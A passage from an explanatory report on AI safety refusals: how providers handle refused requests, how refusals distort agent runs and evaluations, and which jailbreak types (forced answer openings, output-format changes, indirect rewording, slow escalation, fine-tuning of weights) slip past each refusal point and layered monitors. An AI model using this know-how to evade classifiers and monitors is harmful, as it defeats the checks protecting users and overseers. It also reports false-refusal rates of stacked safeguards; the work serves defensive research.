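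Anthropic also had one safeguard that users couldn't see, which limited Fable 5's help with developing frontier language models. Fortune (2026) reported that the company apologised after criticism from researchers and made the safeguard visible, while warning that users might see more false positives as it refined its classifiers. Users who see a refusal know to try something else, though they may find it more annoying than a worse answer they don't know was limited.

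Rephrasing works best when the user knows what caused the refusal. Claude's checks also cover files, search results, stored memory and material from connected services, so the cause may be something the user never typed. The refused request stays in the conversation, and Anthropic tells developers to remove or rewrite it because otherwise the refusals will continue. App users who switch back to Fable can run into the same problem, and the help page suggests editing the earlier message first. If users turn off automatic switching, a refusal pauses the conversation until they edit the message or choose another model.

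Google's interface returns less to developers after a late refusal. If a filter blocks the request or the answer, the call fails with an error and doesn't return the blocked content, according to Google's *Safety settings*. The error code does distinguish a suspected jailbreak from a general safety block. A failed call is also easy to notice, whereas Anthropic warns developers that software that only counts errors will miss its models' refusals.

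OpenAI's *Safety checks* says that when a user may be violating its policies, the company may delay the stream while it runs additional checks. If the checks fail, the user sees no tokens, so a refusal that would have come partway through the answer comes before it instead. Like buffering the whole answer, this protects against partial disclosure but makes the user wait longer, though only users suspected of a violation face the delay.

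According to OpenAI's help page for GPT-5.6, such a user sees a notice that the request needs additional safety checks. If these fail, the message is "This content can't be shown". While waiting, the user may be able to retry with a faster and less capable model. OpenAI says that this control never switches models without telling the user. After a block, it advises users to narrow the request and leave out unnecessary detail, but adds that new wording doesn't change whether a request is allowed.

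OpenAI's checks can also affect later requests. After many flagged requests about biology or cybersecurity, the additional checks may run on everything the account sends to certain models. A researcher whose work resembles misuse could therefore face delays on unrelated requests because of false positives. *Safety checks* adds that an organisation with repeated high-risk requests gets an error and a warning email and, if such requests continue, can lose access to the model, usually after seven days. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, which covers GPT-6 Cyber, warns that customers whose data the company doesn't retain may get an error in the middle of a stream, so they can still lose a partial answer.

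Refusals can waste the most work in long agent tasks. An agent that makes 200 model calls, each with an independent 0.1% chance of a wrongful refusal, has an 18% chance of at least one. When another Claude model takes over partway through a streamed answer, it receives the text but not the first model's reasoning, and the developer has to discard any unfinished tool call. Continuing the partial answer keeps the results of tools that have already run on Anthropic's servers, while starting again runs and bills them a second time. In a task with several agents, only the refused agent changes model.

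Evaluators can mistake an answer lost to refusal for a lack of ability. *Fallbacks*, from the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, explains that a refused task typically scores zero, the same as a failed attempt. The software can instead report refusals as errors or let a second Claude model take over, and it records which model produced each answer.

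## Which attacks does each refusal point miss, and do several points together miss fewer?

A jailbreak can change the request, the opening of the answer, the form of the output, the sampling settings, the language, the course of a conversation, the model's weights, or several of these at once. Each refusal point can react only to changes in its input.

In the table below, a refusal point "sees" an attack if the attack changes something the point reads, though the point may still misjudge what it reads. It is "blind" if the attack changes nothing it reads, and "altered" if the attack changes whatever would have produced the refusal, such as the model's first words or its weights. Cells marked E are based on experiments, and cells marked R are based on reasoning about the refusal point's position in the generation.

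| What the attack changes | Classifier on the request | Internal state at the end of the request | Chain of thought | First words of the answer | Change of course partway through | Outside monitor on the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Sees (E) | Sees (E) | Sees (E) | Sees (E) | Sees (E) | Sees, if it also reads the request (E) |
| Opening of the answer | Blind (R) | Blind (R) | Altered (E) | Altered (E) | Sees (E) | Sees (E) |
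| Form of the output | Sees only the instruction (R) | Sees only the instruction (R) | Sees (R) | Sees only the instruction (R) | Sees (E) | Sees, but can misread it without the request (E) |
| Sampling settings | Blind (R) | Blind (R) | Altered (R) | Altered (E) | Altered (R) | Sees the resulting answer (R) |
| Language | Sees (E) | Sees (E) | Sees (R) | Sees (E) | Sees (R) | Sees (R) |
| Course of a conversation | Sees, if it reads every turn (E) | Sees (R) | Sees (R) | Sees (E) | Sees (R) | Sees, if it reads every turn (R) |
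| Weights | Blind (R) | Altered (E) | Altered (E) | Altered (E) | Altered (E) | Sees the resulting answer (R) |

An input classifier doesn't read the model's answer, so an attacker can't influence it by forcing the answer's first words. But it can miss a conversation that escalates slowly if it checks each message without reading the earlier ones.

Attacks that change the form of the output usually make the model's answers somewhat worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions under two such attacks, and its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. They worry about the difference between the two because it suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce accuracy even less.

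### Attacks on the request reach every point

Changing the request affects every refusal point, so this kind of attack is the most likely to make several points fail together. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, wrote 647 harmful requests at three levels of explicitness, each with the same intent across levels. Gemma-4-31B answered 12 of them in the bluntest wording and 340 in the most indirect. In total, it refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered them in a softer wording, and two graders rated at least one answer harmful for 86% of these.

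Karne then tested seven monitors, each set to flag 1% of ordinary chats. Four were text classifiers and three read the model's activations. All seven caught a larger share of the requests the model refused than of the ones it answered. Of the 344 requests, the best monitor missed 153 and the worst missed 321.

The model and the monitors probably both treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. Karne computed the average change in Qwen3Guard's activations from indirect to blunt versions of requests, then added it to the activations for indirect requests without changing their text. The share flagged rose from 26% to 100%. A change computed only from harmless requests raised it to 96%, so Qwen3Guard was reacting largely to bluntness itself.

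Training can reduce this weakness. After Karne trained Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests at every level of explicitness, it caught 89% of the indirect requests that the model answered, up from 24%. But it wrongly flagged 9.4% of the harmless requests in XSTest, up from 0.4%.

Because the harmfulness signal can persist when the model complies, an internal probe could catch some attacks that the model fails to refuse. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested this on 15 models with reworded requests. They set each monitor to raise as many false alarms as the model's own refusals did. At the end of the request, the Latent Guard monitor's reading was largely independent of whether the model refused, but it caught only 23% of harmful requests, while the model refused 32%. Just before the answer, it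 caught 44%, but its reading mostly tracked the model's own decision.

Even the 44% is partly an artefact, because they counted refusals by matching phrases. They audited 135 replies to harmful requests that this method had counted as answers, and only 13 gave harmful help.

Whether Latent Guard or Llama Guard 3 is better evidently depends on the requests. Zhao and colleagues reported a large lead for Latent Guard on persuasion attacks, but Mishra and colleagues found Llama Guard 3 ahead in every model when both raised false alarms equally often. In Karne's results, Latent Guard missed 261 of the 344 requests and Llama Guard 3 missed 321.

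### When someone can change the weights

Someone who runs an open model can leave out every outside classifier, leaving only the refusals built into the weights. Fine-tuning can weaken those too, even by accident. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 138 versions of eight chat models on harmless data. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points.

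How much training weakened refusal depended on the type of data. Llama-3.1-8B originally complied with 0.7% of harmful requests. After 200 training steps on general or coding instructions, it complied with 34 to 59%, depending on the dataset and the random seed. It still refused almost all harmful requests after the same amount of training on maths problems or medical questions.

The researchers tested whether these models had stopped detecting harmful requests or had only stopped refusing them. They trained probes on each original model and applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probes ranked a harmful request above a harmless one at least 99.87% of the time in every version, even a version of Ministral-8B that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

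At the last token of the chat template, just before the answer, the model's representations of harmful requests had moved closer to those of harmless ones. In the versions with weakened refusals, the probe at this token missed a median of 39% of harmful requests at its original threshold. Versions whose compliance had risen more kept less of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests at this token (a rank correlation of −0.87). So the fine-tuning seems to have weakened the step from recognising harm to refusing.

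The harmfulness signal that Zhao and colleagues measured also largely survived training on harmful data. After Zhang and colleagues trained models on harmful answers, the probe version of Any-Depth Alignment still stopped about 90% of harmful answers in Gemma-2 and nearly all of them in Llama 2.

These findings are useful to a provider who hosts the model and lets customers fine-tune it. A customer's training may weaken the model's refusals, but the provider still runs the probe, and the customer can't switch it off. The results of Cao and colleagues also suggest placing the probe on the last token of the request, where it needs no new threshold after fine-tuning. But their main tests used openly harmful requests, and the reworded requests that Mishra and colleagues used were hard to detect at that token even without fine-tuning.

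The surviving signal doesn't protect a model whose weights are public. Anyone who downloads the model chooses the software that runs it and can leave out the probe as easily as an outside classifier. The model may still represent a request as harmful, but without the probe nothing turns that into a refusal. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend their method for deployments where the operator controls the software.

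A developer can't undo a release either. Tse, Galeev and colleagues at Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) that after release, a developer can no longer see how people use the model. A later safety fix helps only if users install it. They add that running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes a lot of computing power and expertise, so well-resourced attackers pose most of the risk from these models. That barrier is lower for smaller models.

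Researchers have had limited success making safeguards that survive fine-tuning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the best tamper-resistant methods for removing dangerous knowledge withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. It describes careful selection of the training data as a state-of-the-art alternative. If a model never learned something dangerous, its owner can't recover that knowledge just by removing refusals, but could still try to teach it to the model.

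### The arithmetic of layers

A provider who controls the software can combine several checks. If three checks each miss 10% of attacks and their errors are independent, only 0.1% of attacks get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

Now suppose that 5% of attacks evade all three for a shared reason, while each check still misses 10% overall. Each must then miss about 5.26% of the other attacks. If those misses are independent, the combined miss rate is

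0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526³ ≈ 0.0501,

or 5.01%, about fifty times the independent figure. More checks with the same weakness can never bring it below 5%.

Each added check also increases false refusals, because any one check can block a request. If each check wrongly refuses 1% of harmless requests, independently of the others, then *n* checks wrongly refuse a fraction 1 − 0.99^*n* of them.

| Number of checks | Attacks missed, independent errors | Attacks missed, 5% evade all checks | Harmless requests refused |
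|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.26% | 1.99% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% | 2.97% |
| 7 | 0.00001% | 5.00% | 6.79% |

With the shared weakness, going from two checks to seven barely reduces the missed attacks but more than triples the false refusals. When checks make the same mistakes, more attacks get through but fewer harmless requests are refused. If all the checks wrongly refuse the same 1% of harmless requests, the total stays at 1% however many checks there are.

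To keep total false alarms at 1% with three independent checks, an operator would have to limit each to about 0.33%, and each would then miss more attacks. Karne measured this trade-off with seven monitors. Together they missed 184 of the 344 requests under a shared limit of 1% false alarms, while the best one alone missed 153. The best pair missed 108 when each monitor had its own 1% limit, but it raised false alarms on 1.8% of ordinary chats. At that same rate, the best single monitor missed 116, so the pair caught only eight more requests.

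### How independent are real checks?

For two checks with miss rates *p₁* and *p₂*, the share of attacks that both miss is

*p₁p₂* + *ρ*√(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*)*p₂*(1 − *p₂*)),

where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, use this identity to show how far a pair falls short of independence. If both checks miss 10%, together they miss 1% when *ρ* is 0 and 5.5% when *ρ* is 0.5.

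Two checks can miss many of the same attacks, or their errors can be nearly independent. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested checks that decide whether a software agent may carry out a proposed action, using 560 actions that should have been blocked. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of them. If their errors had been independent, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both judges, but 5.2% did, a correlation of about 0.43. A set of fixed text rules missed 13.4% alone, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and one of the judges, almost exactly what independent errors would produce.

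A check can therefore add a lot to the combination without being the most accurate, and making a check more accurate doesn't always improve the combination. An extra pack of rules made the rule set more accurate on its own, but caught nothing that three judges had all missed.

However, the rules missed 52.9% of actions from areas they weren't written for. Different kinds of checks may fail independently, but each still has to work reasonably well on the traffic it receives.

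Alotaibi and Ahmed ran an automated attack on Vicuna-7B, an old model that refuses relatively little. The attack succeeded 74% of the time without safeguards, 3.0% with one guard model that checked both the request and the answer, and 2.3% with all seven safeguards they tested. The difference between 3.0% and 2.3% is too small to distinguish from chance. The guard model alone wrongly refused 26% of 100 harmless requests, while the full set of safeguards wrongly refused 83%.

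When the researchers tested each safeguard separately, 60% of the harmless requests were refused by at least one of them. The full stack also refused 23 requests that no safeguard had refused alone. Two of the safeguards change how the model generates its answer, so combining them can produce refusals that neither causes alone. An operator therefore can't work out a stack's false-refusal rate by testing each safeguard separately.

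Without the guard model, layering helped more, but less than the separate tests suggested. The attack succeeded 65% of the time against the strongest of the six remaining safeguards alone and 57% against all six together. Based on the separate tests, the expected rate against all six was 47%.

### One strong check or several?

One strong check may work better than several because it can use the whole allowance of false refusals where it helps most. It can also read the request and the answer together, so it can catch attacks that two classifiers miss when each reads only one of them. When Anthropic replaced two such classifiers with a single exchange classifier, testers found serious vulnerabilities about half as often.

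The case for several checks is that any single one has weaknesses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that no single technique guarantees enough safety. It compares AI safety with nuclear safety, where plants must run reliably but also need surveillance and emergency plans in case they fail. A second check can also cover a change that the first can't detect, as an input classifier does when an attack forces the model's first words.

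The experiments support starting with a strong check that reads the full exchange, then adding one that works differently. Cunningham and colleagues' probe complemented their separate classifier, and Yang's fixed rules complemented a judge. A second guard model trained on similar data is less promising. An added check should catch attacks that the existing ones miss, and the total false-refusal rate should be measured with all the checks running together.

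A fixed test set can't show how well several checks together stop attackers who adapt. If 5% of the attacks in a test get past every check, the measured miss rate is 5%, but an attacker who finds one of those attacks may be able to reuse it and succeed nearly every time. Yang's tests included no adaptive attacker, and Yang warns that even two checks with independent errors offer no protection against someone who searches for the cases that both miss.

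In the stack of defences around Vicuna-7B, a probe in the model's middle layers blocked 89% of plainly worded harmful requests but none of the prompts optimised by the automated attack. The stack's filter for unlikely text blocked every prompt in one class of attack and none in another.

The guard model blocked at least 96% of prompts in all three of these tests. Alotaibi and Ahmed then used a second kind of attack, in which another model rewrote its own prompts. This attack had one thirtieth of the first one's search budget but succeeded against the guard model 19% of the time, compared with 3% for the first. Even a test with an adaptive attacker therefore measures a system's strength only against that kind of attacker.
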